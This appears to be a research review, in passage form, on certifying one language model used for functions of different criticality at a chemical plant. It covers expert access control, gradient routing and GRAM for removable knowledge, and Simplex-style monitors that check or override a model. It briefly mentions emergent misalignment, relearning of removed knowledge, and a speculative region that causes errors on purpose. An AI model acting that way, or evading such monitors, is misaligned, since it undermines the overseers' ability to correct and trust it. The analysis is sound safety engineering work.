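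They then tried a more conventional design, a low-rank adapter of almost the same size with a switch to turn it off for unauthorized requests. On 200 test prompts without authorization, the adapter still made 1,225 calls, about 0.04 percent of the 2.9 million it made with authorization. This was one implementation, tested after the main study, and a better switch might have stopped every call. But the result gives a certifier a reason to count what runs instead of relying on a setting.

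Training isolation was tested by training the private experts three times from different starting points. A digital fingerprint of the public weights was the same before and after each run.

Usefulness varied from test to test:

| Model and test | Public experts | Private experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tasks similar to the training data | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen, tasks from another benchmark | 50.7% | 72.0% |
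| Qwen, sealed test | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tasks similar to the training data | 9% | 36% |

The researchers ran the sealed test of 160 cases only after finalizing the model and the analysis. The public experts solved 24 cases and the private experts solved 23. The access control worked there too, so the private experts were isolated, but they did not help. On the other benchmark, the adapter scored 70.7 percent, about the same as the private experts. The private experts' main advantage over the adapter is therefore isolation.

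When the researchers ran the original model and the unauthorized requests in separate batches, the outputs differed in 15 of the 100 cases similar to the training data and 99 of the 100 from the other benchmark, even though no private expert had run. Huang and Singh note that separate batches can introduce numerical or scheduling differences. The company would therefore also need a batch-invariant server to compare the control room's answers bit for bit before and after a payroll update.

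### What has to be trusted

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a protection to hold. In this system it includes:

- the services that identify users and set their permissions
- the code that turns a permission into a mask and applies it during routing
- the signed records that identify the installed model and experts
- the separation of stored results between requests
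- the logging that auditors rely on.

These components do the job of an avionics kernel, so the avionics rule for partitioning software would require them to meet at least the assurance level of the most critical function they separate. The router's learned scores are not among these components, because no finite score can overcome −∞. Engineers can therefore examine this boundary with the usual software methods, without first explaining what the weights do.

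The list is still long, and Huang and Singh add that a fault in the host computer or the GPU's low-level code could also defeat the protection. They did not analyze whether timing or memory use could reveal what the private experts are doing. They tested only one private pool at a time, but the company would need more than one if payroll and the press office each had their own.

### What the functions still share

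Suppose the company puts payroll's new training into private experts and never authorizes control-room requests to use them. After a payroll update, control-room requests run on exactly the same weights as before. As long as the trusted software works and the server isolates requests, the company would not have to retest the control room because of the new payroll weights. Partitioning provided the same benefit for updates to the maintenance log.

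Separate expert modules do not isolate behavior that was already in the shared layers. Qwen solved half of the tool-use tasks from the other benchmark without any private experts, so denying access to those experts did not remove the skill. The functions also share any errors in the public model, and correcting an error would mean changing weights that every function uses. In BAR, upgrading the original model means retraining all the domain experts.

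The amount of shared computation also limits how much verification the company could avoid. In the invented avionics module, partitioning meant that 90,000 of the 100,000 lines of code did not need Level A verification. The private experts in Qwen have 151 million weights, about half a percent of the model. If only payroll used them, the control room would still depend on nearly all the other weights.

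FlexOlmo has a better ratio, since its seven private experts hold about 30 billion of its 37 billion weights. If a mask like Huang and Singh's limited the control room to the public model and one expert, the control room's answers would depend on about 11 billion weights. But 7 billion of those belong to the public model, which was trained on a trillion tokens of general web text, and during that training text on any subject could change any of its weights.

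## Confining what a model learns to chosen parameters

Gradient routing trains a model so that chosen text can change only chosen weights. Developers can later delete those weights, and with them most of what the model learned from that text. Researchers developed the method mainly to keep dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, from users who have no good reason to need it. If the company trained its own model, it could instead use gradient routing to prevent payroll text from changing the control room's weights, starting at the first training step.

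### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried the method on a small model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted to be able to remove what it had learned from stories about forests, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They labeled the data. Any story with a word such as "forest" or "tree" in it counted as a forest story, which covered 20 percent of the stories.
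2. They added neurons, the small units that make up a feedforward network, to some layers. They also set a mask, a list of numbers that multiply the gradient. A 0 blocks an update and a 1 lets it through.
3. They trained the model from scratch. The whole network took part in predicting every story, but on chosen words in forest stories the mask directed the learning to the new neurons.
4. They deleted the new neurons, a step known as ablation, and trained the model very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

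The earlier example with two weights shows how a mask can slow learning. Payroll's gradient was (3, 1) and the step size was 0.01. Suppose the first weight is shared, and the second belongs to a payroll region that the server switches off for control-room requests. The mask changes the gradient to (0, 1), so only the payroll weight moves and the control room's answers stay the same. But the payroll loss now falls by about 0.01 × (0 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 0.01 instead of 0.10, because changing the shared weight would have contributed the other 0.09.

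The story model also became worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, and the loss of quality grew with the amount of data that Cloud and colleagues routed. When every forest story was labeled, leaving those stories out of training, which is called data filtering, was more robust than gradient routing. Gradient routing did better when some labels were missing. The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports that with half of the forest stories labeled, loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 with gradient routing and about 0.3 with filtering.

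### Absorption

Routing helps even with stories nobody labeled, although the mask does nothing to them. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that the labeled forest stories build up useful features in the new neurons, which then help to predict unlabeled forest stories. The remaining error would be small, so training would do little to build the same features elsewhere.

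In another experiment, they confined learning from the word "California" to one of the numbers that a model's layers pass to each other. After training, that number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed learning from those words. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed learning from 20 word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to one region. They then removed the region, repaired the model and retrained it on two virology texts. The loss on virology was then 0.182 higher than at the start, against 0.032 on general web text. Leaving the 20 routed pieces out of the calculation hardly changed the virology figure.

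Before the repair, however, removing the virology region raised the loss on general text by 1.939, more than it raised the loss on virology text. The rest of the model evidently depended on the region.

Absorption needs this kind of sharing because the region can absorb unlabeled text only if it is running while the model processes that text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which runs only one subject's expert at a time. Removing its forest expert removed the skill only when every forest story had a label. Avionics engineers would prefer DEMix's stricter separation, but it doesn't protect against missing labels.

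### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version Selective Gradient Masking. The original masks acted on the values passing between layers, which disturbed training in other parts of the network and still let routed text change some shared weights. The new version calculates all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. For a model with a removable biology region, the rules are:

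| Training text | Weights that run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Only the biology region |
| Labeled as something else | All except the biology region | All except the biology region |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

In their first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to weights they could remove. They left some of the Spanish text unlabeled and measured how much of it leaked into the other weights. Leakage is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to do equally well in Spanish, divided by the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens. When 20 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled, or 144 million tokens, the model did as well in Spanish after removal as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so the leakage was about 0.7 percent. For data filtering, leakage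 is 100 percent by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

Leakage fell steadily as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, although even the largest of these models is tiny. Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring the size of the updates that unlabeled text caused in each group of weights. Spanish text caused much larger updates in the Spanish region than English text did. In the other weights, the two languages caused updates of about equal size, so size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

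Their second test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. The researchers compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on biology to measure how much text it needed to match an ordinary model.

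| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

Unlearning tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, and the low figure suggests that RMU mostly hid it. Selective Gradient Masking did more than hide it, although it had part of its advantage because its model was slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared that model with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, it was about as robust as the weakly filtered one. It relearned the biology faster at first, so some of it was probably easy to recover.

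The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 percent, or 5 percent by the calculation in the paper's appendix. In medicine, chemistry and the environment, the loss was equivalent to 38 percent of the training compute, which shows that confining one subject and then removing it can damage knowledge of related subjects. This matters to the company because its control room depends on chemistry.

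Strict masking also made the model worse at the confined subject. Before removal, an ordinary model could have matched its performance in biology with 85 percent less compute. Looser masks reduced this penalty to 30 percent, and the penalty after removal was still 88 percent. The company would care about the penalty before removal, since it wants payroll to work well.

### GRAM

Roland and colleagues developed the method further in July 2026. Their gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) give a model one removable module per subject. Each layer has a large core feedforward network and several small modules, usually about a tenth as wide. The output of the layer is

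h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Attention and everything else outside the modules count as part of the core for training purposes.

Suppose the company trained such a model with a payroll module. Two probabilities would control how strictly training separates it from the core:

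| Training text | What runs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | The core and the payroll module | The payroll module, and with probability p_as also the core |
| General | The core, and with probability p_cr also one module chosen at random | Everything that ran |

A higher p_as lets the core learn more from payroll text, which improves the model but makes payroll harder to remove. A higher p_cr prepares the core to work with a module switched on. In their experiments with real data, Roland and colleagues set p_as to 0.5 and p_cr to 0.2, so half of the specialist batches also updated the core.

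A careless implementation can undermine these rules. Training programs often add up the gradients from several small batches before they change any weights. Once general and payroll gradients are in the same sum, nobody can separate them. Before adding each batch's gradient, the researchers therefore froze the parts that the batch must not change, much as a kernel has to handle every register at every switch. In a single test with 200 million weights, their earlier, simpler procedure greatly affected how well the modules learned their own subjects.

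### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure results as a compute ratio, because equal differences in loss can stand for very different amounts of training. Late in training, even a small improvement takes a lot of computation. The ratio is

compute ratio = s(ℓ) / s(ℓ₀).

Here ℓ is the loss of the tested model on some subject, and ℓ₀ is the final loss of an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. The function s gives the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a given loss. A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good as the finished ordinary model, and a ratio of 0.5 means it is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training.

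To obtain s, the researchers fit a curve to the ordinary model's loss during training,

L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α),

and read it backward. Suppose the ordinary model ends at a loss of 2.00 after 100,000 steps, with invented values of α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0. It would have passed a loss of 2.10 after about 61,000 steps, so a model with that loss has a compute ratio of 0.61. A ratio well below 1 can therefore correspond to a loss only 5 percent higher.

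### Removal is not absence

The first test of GRAM used Simple Stories, a set of two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics each got their own module, and the other 44 trained the core of a model with 26 million weights. The comparison was with five separate models trained with data filtering, one on the 44 topics alone and four that each added one of the other four.

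GRAM's compute ratio averaged 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for the filtered models. With only the module for stories about aliens switched on, GRAM's ratio on stories about deadlines was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model trained without any deadline stories.

A model with no training on a topic can still be as good at it as an ordinary model most of the way through training. Stories about deadlines, for example, use the same grammar, the same kinds of characters and mostly the same words as the other stories. Deleting a module removes what was specific to the topic but leaves the general skill. GRAM's lower score is weak evidence of better removal, because its core was also slightly worse, at 0.94 against 0.96, and the averages over all removed topics were almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.78.

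The models' stories show the same thing. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring noise outside. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it had Samuel find tiny silver robots working in the fields, and the filtered model also produced a robot. Both robot stories were coherent, and a reader would not have noticed anything missing from either.

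A little fine-tuning on the removed topics raised their average ratio from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. GRAM therefore supports the claim that removing a module leaves roughly the model that filtering would have produced, but not the claim that the model can't do the task or can't learn it again.

### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers. It had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each module's subject had about 40 million tokens of text, compared with 16 billion for the core. GRAM again came close to matching filtering, with a fifth of the training compute, because one run replaced five. An unlearning method called MaxEnt looked effective until the researchers fine-tuned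 the model on 512 passages, which restored most of the removed ability.

A simpler method did about as well in this test. It trains a core on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a low-rank adapter for each subject. But GRAM did better when labels were missing. With half the data unlabeled, its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Absorption again seems to be the reason, though the researchers have not confirmed this.

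They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with the virology module on and the others off. As the models grew, the ratio on removed subjects fell further below 1 for both GRAM and filtering. They suggest that a small model's skill at any subject is mostly general language ability, whereas a larger model also learns the subject's details, which disappear with the module. They trained the two largest sizes only once. The 5-billion run also used the improved gradient procedure with settings meant for the old one, so its virology score is out of line with the rest.

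The trend is also measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note in their blog post that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model without its virology module may be better at virology than a small model that still has its own.

Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, does not use GRAM in any production model, and *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company is not sure it ever will. The tests measured only how well the models predict text. Anthropic's assistants would also need later training to follow instructions, and nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive it.

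### Objections and replies

A reader on the forum LessWrong asked Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues whether removing knowledge is still useful once models can work out what is missing or learn it from their context. They replied that the same question applies to data filtering, and that a developer can watch for someone feeding a model large amounts of virology. An attacker also has to do more work when the model must derive the knowledge than when it can remember it. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable in the same way, and recommend it only as one of several layers of protection.

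Readers of *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* raised objections that apply more directly to the company. One reader argued that developers of leading models care most about performance, where filtering has the advantage, and that nobody had tested whether routed models resist relearning. Shilov's and Roland's groups have since tested this, with good results on small models, but the performance disadvantage remains.

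Another reader gave a 63 percent chance that the rest of the network would still learn much of the confined behavior, because gradients pass back through the confined weights into earlier layers. Selective Gradient Masking blocks this for labeled text by setting the earlier layers' gradients to zero. Nothing blocks it for unlabeled text, and the leakage of about 0.7 percent in the Spanish test is the best available measure of how much gets through.

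A third reader imagined a region that could recognize when it was not being trained and then cause errors on purpose, which the rest of the network would learn to correct. The scenario is speculative, but in these methods a region that runs without being updated ordinarily still affects the loss, and so affects what other weights learn.

The most fundamental objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two cleanly. Cloud and colleagues note that much of what someone needs to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. The same problem arises for the control room, because the chemistry it relies on also appears in any press release about the plant's products.

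Gradient routing and GRAM also have to start with an untrained model, whereas most companies start from a finished one. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead add new experts to a trained mixture of experts and move hazardous knowledge into them. Deleting those experts from one Qwen model lowered its score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed its score on a general test by less than 3. Some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts and the shared weights, so the method needs a round of unlearning to remove the rest. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply routing after the original training to confine cheating on tasks to an adapter, which they then remove.

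### Why a removable module is not a partition

These methods are meant to make a capability removable, whereas avionics partitioning is meant to keep one function from disturbing another. A developer who wants to restrict virology needs the skill to disappear when its module is removed and to be hard to recover. The company needs payroll training, including bad payroll training, to leave the control room's advice unchanged, and it doesn't matter if the assistant there can still calculate wages.

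GRAM can give part of that assurance if the server switches off the payroll module for every control-room request, just as it could limit private experts to authorized requests. The module then has no effect while the model handles those requests, but it may have affected the core during training. Payroll text changes the core directly if p_as is above zero, and if p_cr is above zero, the payroll module sometimes runs on general text and the core adjusts to what the module adds.

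If both probabilities are zero and the labels are perfect, the core's weights depend only on general text. The company could then change its payroll data without changing the control room's answers, as the definition of noninterference for training data requires. This strict version reduces performance, and the researchers measured the loss on Simple Stories by varying one probability at a time. With p_as at zero, the core's compute ratio was 0.90, compared with 0.97 when specialist text always updated the core. The ratio on the modules' own topics was 0.88 instead of 1.04. The control room would therefore lose some of the skill it gains from other functions' training.

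With p_cr set to zero, the modules never learned from general stories. The core scored 0.98 on those stories with all modules off but 0.87 with one on, which is the most direct measurement of interference in the GRAM experiments. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, the core came to depend on having a module running, and its score without one fell to 0.79. Training can thus reduce this interference, but only by letting the core and modules affect each other while the core learns.

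Some requests may need several modules at once, such as an operator's question about both chemistry and the plant's own equipment. In the 800-million-weight model, the compute ratio on virology was about the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on. Combining the low-rank adapters made them worse on every subject. Roland and colleagues had never trained GRAM with all its modules on, and say they have no clear explanation for why it combines them so well.

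Four modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations. The published results cover six: all off, each module alone, and all four together. The other ten, which include every pair, are not reported. If the modules met the Alternative Gold Standard, testing such combinations would be unnecessary. Here the only evidence is the tests, and their results are averages over many texts.

The layer equation shows why the tests do not guarantee robust partitioning. Each layer adds the outputs of all active modules and passes on only the sum. If the chemistry module contributes (1.0, 0.5) and the equipment module (0.3, −0.2), the next layer receives (1.3, 0.3), and the two contributions cannot be separated from those numbers alone. The equation also puts no limit on a module's output. The tests used modules that had trained normally, but robust partitioning has to hold even when neighboring software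 is faulty. A badly trained equipment module could contribute (30, −20) and far outweigh the chemistry module in any request that used both.

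## Certifying functions that cannot be partitioned

If the company cannot show that training the model for payroll leaves its control-room advice unchanged, it can argue for safety in three other ways. It can hold the whole model to the standard of its most critical function and test all its functions together, give each function its own model, or use conventional software to check and override the model's output. Engineers in many industries already do all three, but each is harder with a general-purpose model.

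### The same rule outside aviation

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, ranks safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4 (strictest). If one program performs functions at different levels, its developers must treat all of it as belonging to the highest of those levels, much as in avionics, unless they can show either that the functions are independent in both space and time or that any violation of independence is controlled. Partitioning meets the first condition, and software that catches a fault's effects after the fault has spread could meet the second.

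ISO 26262, the counterpart for road vehicles, has a similar rule and defines two relevant terms. Freedom from interference means that no fault in one element can cascade into another and violate a safety requirement. Independence also rules out common-cause failures. A maintenance log that overwrites the landing function's data causes a cascading failure. If one faulty sensor sends wrong data to two functions, they fail from a common cause even though neither interfered with the other.

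A learned model can have both cascading and common-cause failures. Training it for payroll could make its advice to the control room worse, which would be a cascading failure. A confusion between two solvents that dates from its original training would be a common-cause failure.

### Testing everything after every update

If nobody has mitigated the interference between functions on a multicore processor, the FAA already calls for testing them together in the final configuration. For the company, that configuration would be the exact weights, prompts, output formats and server settings that the control room will use. Changing any weight creates a new configuration, so every function needs retesting.

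The number of tests depends on how rare dangerous answers must be. If a fraction p of answers is dangerous, the chance of seeing none in n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, the testers need this chance to be at most 5 percent, which requires about

n = 3 / p

tests without a single dangerous answer. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 tests. If one answer turns out to be dangerous, they need about 47,000 in total.

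Suppose the control room needs that limit, while payroll and the press office each need only 1 in 100, which takes 300 tests per function. The company updates the model every month. A specialist takes five minutes to judge an answer and can spend 1,500 hours a year judging answers. These numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Answers to judge per year | Hours | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three functions at the control room's level, after every update | 1,080,000 | 90,000 | 60 |
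| Each function at its own level, after every update | 367,200 | 30,600 | about 20 |
| Partitioned, with the control room retested only for its own two updates a year | 67,200 | 5,600 | about 4 |

The first row applies the highest-level rule literally. A regulator might accept the second row, because a clumsy press release harms nobody and the control room's own tests would show some of the damage from press-office training. Even then, the company needs about five times as many specialists as it would with partitioning. At a limit of 1 in a million, the control room alone would need 3 million judgments per update, which would take 250,000 hours.

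The company could cut these costs by having another model judge the answers, provided the two models do not make the same mistakes. It would also have to draw its test questions from real use, because asking more of the usual questions would not have revealed the misalignment that returned when a prompt requested a Python string.

A high assurance level also requires more than tests. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) points out that a machine-learning model's behavior cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. Its assurance framework therefore covers how developers collect, select and label data, and whether the data are representative. Nobody has shown how to apply Level A rigor to the vast amounts of web text used to train a general-purpose model.

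*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes making oversight of retraining and repeated verification part of certification. The company would then have an orderly way to handle monthly updates, but it would still have to run the tests.

### A separate model for each function

Giving each function its own copy of the model restores the federated architecture. Payroll training then changes only payroll's copy, and the control room can keep a tested version indefinitely. The company pays for more hardware and loses any skills that one function would have gained from another's training. It may need only two copies instead of three, though. Giving the control room its own copy and having the other functions share the second would protect the critical function, much as Boeing separated the 787's flight controls by giving them their own cabinets.

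In the terms of ISO 26262, separate copies give freedom from interference but not independence, because both copies still confuse the two solvents. This shared error hardly matters if one copy writes press releases, but it matters a great deal if the company uses a second model to check the control room's advice. The safety argument then depends on the checker catching the adviser's mistakes. ISO 26262 lets developers divide a requirement at its strictest level, D, between two redundant elements developed to level B, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent.

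Engineers had reason to doubt such claims long before language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Most versions were very reliable across a million test inputs, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of those inputs, far more often than would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed. Different programmers made mistakes on the same parts of the problem because those parts were harder.

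Language models from different makers have even more in common, since developers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models with the same maker or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both maker and architecture differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

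A rough calculation shows how much this could weaken the company's checker. Suppose two models each get 2 percent of control-room questions wrong, and the company notices an error only when their answers differ. If the models fail independently and agree on a third of their shared errors, they give the same wrong answer to about 13 questions in 100,000. If instead one model is wrong 30 percent of the time when the other is, and they agree on 60 percent of those shared errors, the number rises to 360. The 30 percent is invented and the 60 percent comes from multiple-choice tests, so neither is a prediction for a chemical plant. The company would have to measure both on its own questions.

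A second model from another maker is still useful because, in this example, it would catch most of the first model's errors. But the company could not multiply the two error rates together and present the result to a regulator.

### A simple controller that can take over

A checker that works on a different principle is more plausibly independent. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a complex controller normally runs the system while simple, verified software monitors it. If the system approaches an unsafe state, a simple controller takes over. Engineers need high assurance for the monitor, the simple controller, and the separation between these two and the complex controller, but they do not have to prove that the complex controller is correct.

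The control room has at least one function that suits this design. Suppose the model recommends valve settings for tank 4, whose limit is 4 bar, and the plant applies them automatically. The pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar per second, and the inlet valve takes five seconds to close. A small conventional program with its own pressure sensor can keep the tank safe if it starts closing the valve before the pressure exceeds 3.5 bar. This works whether the model chose a bad setting because of a damaged weight, a press release in its context, an error from its original training or something else.

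*Perception Simplex* applied the idea to self-driving cars. A learned model drives, while a conventional program looks for obstacles in the measurements of a laser scanner. Its designers proved that the program detects any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the program is certain to detect an obstacle 0.8 m high within 60 m. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop in that distance. If the model misses an obstacle, the program brakes to a full stop.

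The safety program has so little information that it is cautious and may stop the car for an object in the next lane. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tried to reduce such stops in *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026) by letting the two sides exchange information.

When the safety program rejects an action, it can tell the model which constraint the action violated and ask for another. If the new action also fails the check, the program uses its own fallback. The proof that this is safe has three assumptions:

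- The check never approves an unsafe action, although it may reject safe ones.
- The system starts in a state from which the program has a safe fallback, and that fallback always leads to another such state.
- The system stays within the conditions for which engineers established the other two assumptions.

Every action the system takes is then either one that passed the check or the fallback. But the second assumption covers only what happens after the fallback, so engineers must also make sure that an approved action leaves the fallback able to work. At tank 4, the check has to reject a setting that would raise the pressure to 3.6 bar before the next check, because the valve could no longer close in time, even though 3.6 bar is below the limit. The proof also treats the request for a new action as part of a single step, but a real system would need a deadline for the reply.

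### When the safety program may use the model's output

Information can also flow from the model to the safety program, which is riskier because a fault in the model might then mislead the program that is supposed to catch it. Bansal and colleagues draw the system as a graph, with an arrow from each function to the functions that depend on it. The safety program may use a model output only if no path of arrows, in either direction, connects that output to the function the program guards. This rules out anything the guarded function depends on, since one fault could then disable both the function and the safety program. Using outputs that depend on the guarded function would create a loop, and the researchers leave that case for later work.

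The new design lets the safety program use the model's lane detection while guarding against missed obstacles. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in a neighboring lane. In simulated tests with an obstacle near the car's lane, the car completed 1 of 10 routes with the older design and 7 of 10 with the new one. With an obstacle in its own lane, the car crashed in every run without a safety program and in none with either design. In a separate test of requests for a new action, run in a different simulator, the car finished 29 of 39 routes.

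The guarantee holds only if lane detection is correct. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to a faulty driving decision, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety program. If both detectors fail, the probability of a faulty decision is

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃,

compared with f₁ in the older design. With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, it is 28 percent instead of 10 percent, and 55 percent with no safety program at all. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on the three probabilities.

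They defend the assumption by comparing lane detection to the brakes. A car needs both to drive safely, whatever the safety program does, and Simplex designs already assume working brakes. But the brakes share no weights with the obstacle detector, whereas in these experiments a single end-to-end model produced both the lanes and the obstacles. The researchers count the two outputs as independent because neither is an input to the other. That rules out one kind of cascading failure, but not failures with a common cause. If heavy rain or a flaw in training makes the model misread the whole scene, both outputs may fail together, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

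The tests could not reveal this problem. To simulate a missed obstacle, the researchers replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. They assumed that lane detection was correct throughout, that the sensors worked, and that obstacles stood still.

The same mistake is easy to make at the plant. If the safety program gets the 4 bar limit from the model's summary of the plant's documents, a single misreading may lead the model to recommend 6 bar and the safety program to approve it. An engineer should enter the limit by hand from the approved drawings.

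### When no simple check exists

The model produces many outputs other than valve settings, such as diagnoses. An operator might ask why a reactor's temperature is falling, and the model might answer that a coolant line is blocked when the cause is a failing sensor. To check that answer, a program would have to make its own diagnosis of the reactor. Simplex's first assumption then fails, because no simple test approves only safe answers.

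Payroll code is an intermediate case. A conventional program can run the code on old payrolls and compare the totals, but this test may miss a security flaw like those in the training data that caused emergent misalignment. Such a program can also check the figures in a press release against the accounts, but not whether the text misleads readers.

There may also be no safe fallback. A valve may be safest closed, but a question asked in an emergency may have no safest answer, and refusing to answer would leave the operator without advice when it is needed. A check so strict that it rejects most good answers would make the assistant useless. The older driving design came close to this, finishing one route in ten.

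The company could ask the operator to check each answer. EASA warns that a human in the loop is not enough by itself, since operators may trust a system too much or too little. A person also needs time and the means to recognize a mistake. EASA does allow lighter treatment of software tools when someone fully and independently verifies their output. That might cover payroll code that a programmer reviews line by line, but not advice that an operator follows within seconds.

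Another way is to narrow what the model can produce. It could choose from 40 procedures that the plant's engineers have approved instead of writing free text, and a conventional program could check that the conditions for the chosen procedure hold. A wrong choice could still waste time, but the program would block a procedure that is dangerous in the plant's present state. The control room would lose much of the flexibility that led the company to choose a general-purpose model.

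### Aviation's rules for machine learning at the end of 2026

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for learned components. EASA's main technical document is a non-binding concept paper. The paper's second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue in June and took comments until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a human may be present only remotely or not at all.

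According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft covers AI built for specific jobs and treats artificial general intelligence as beyond what authorities can currently certify. It also covers large language models and would let developers use off-the-shelf ones within strict limits on criticality. Since nobody can trace a learned model's answers to written requirements, developers must instead define the conditions the model is built to handle and show that it performs well within them.

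For the company's model, that could mean a separate set of conditions for each function. These conditions limit the inputs a function receives, but they don't limit how training for another function changes the weights.

The draft also proposes that a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless a failure would be catastrophic. For advanced automation, it proposes that an independent oversight system could replace a watchful human. Such a system would resemble the monitor in a Simplex design and would face the same difficulty when an output has no simple check.

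Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these requirements to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September 10, 2026, the comment period on the first proposal had closed, but EASA had not yet answered the comments or published the second proposal.

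A joint industry committee formed in 2019 is writing the more detailed standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. Supporting information, example uses and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are due by mid-2027. The analysis matters because developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train general-purpose models.

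The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods and imposes no requirements. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn afterward, and favors gradual introduction, starting with less critical uses. A later US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

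Neither the FAA roadmap nor EASA's September summary has a rule for one model that performs several functions at different levels. EASA's suggested questions for applicants begin with the high-level task the system is meant to support, which fits a runway detector better than a general assistant. Until a regulator writes such a rule, an applicant would probably have to follow the existing rule and hold the whole model to the highest level required by any of its functions.

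### Safety cases for general-purpose models

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers and researchers have begun to write them for general-purpose models, but they usually divide the argument by type of harm. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) start from the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. They break this claim down into ways an attacker might use the model, choose test tasks for each, and link the results back to the claim.

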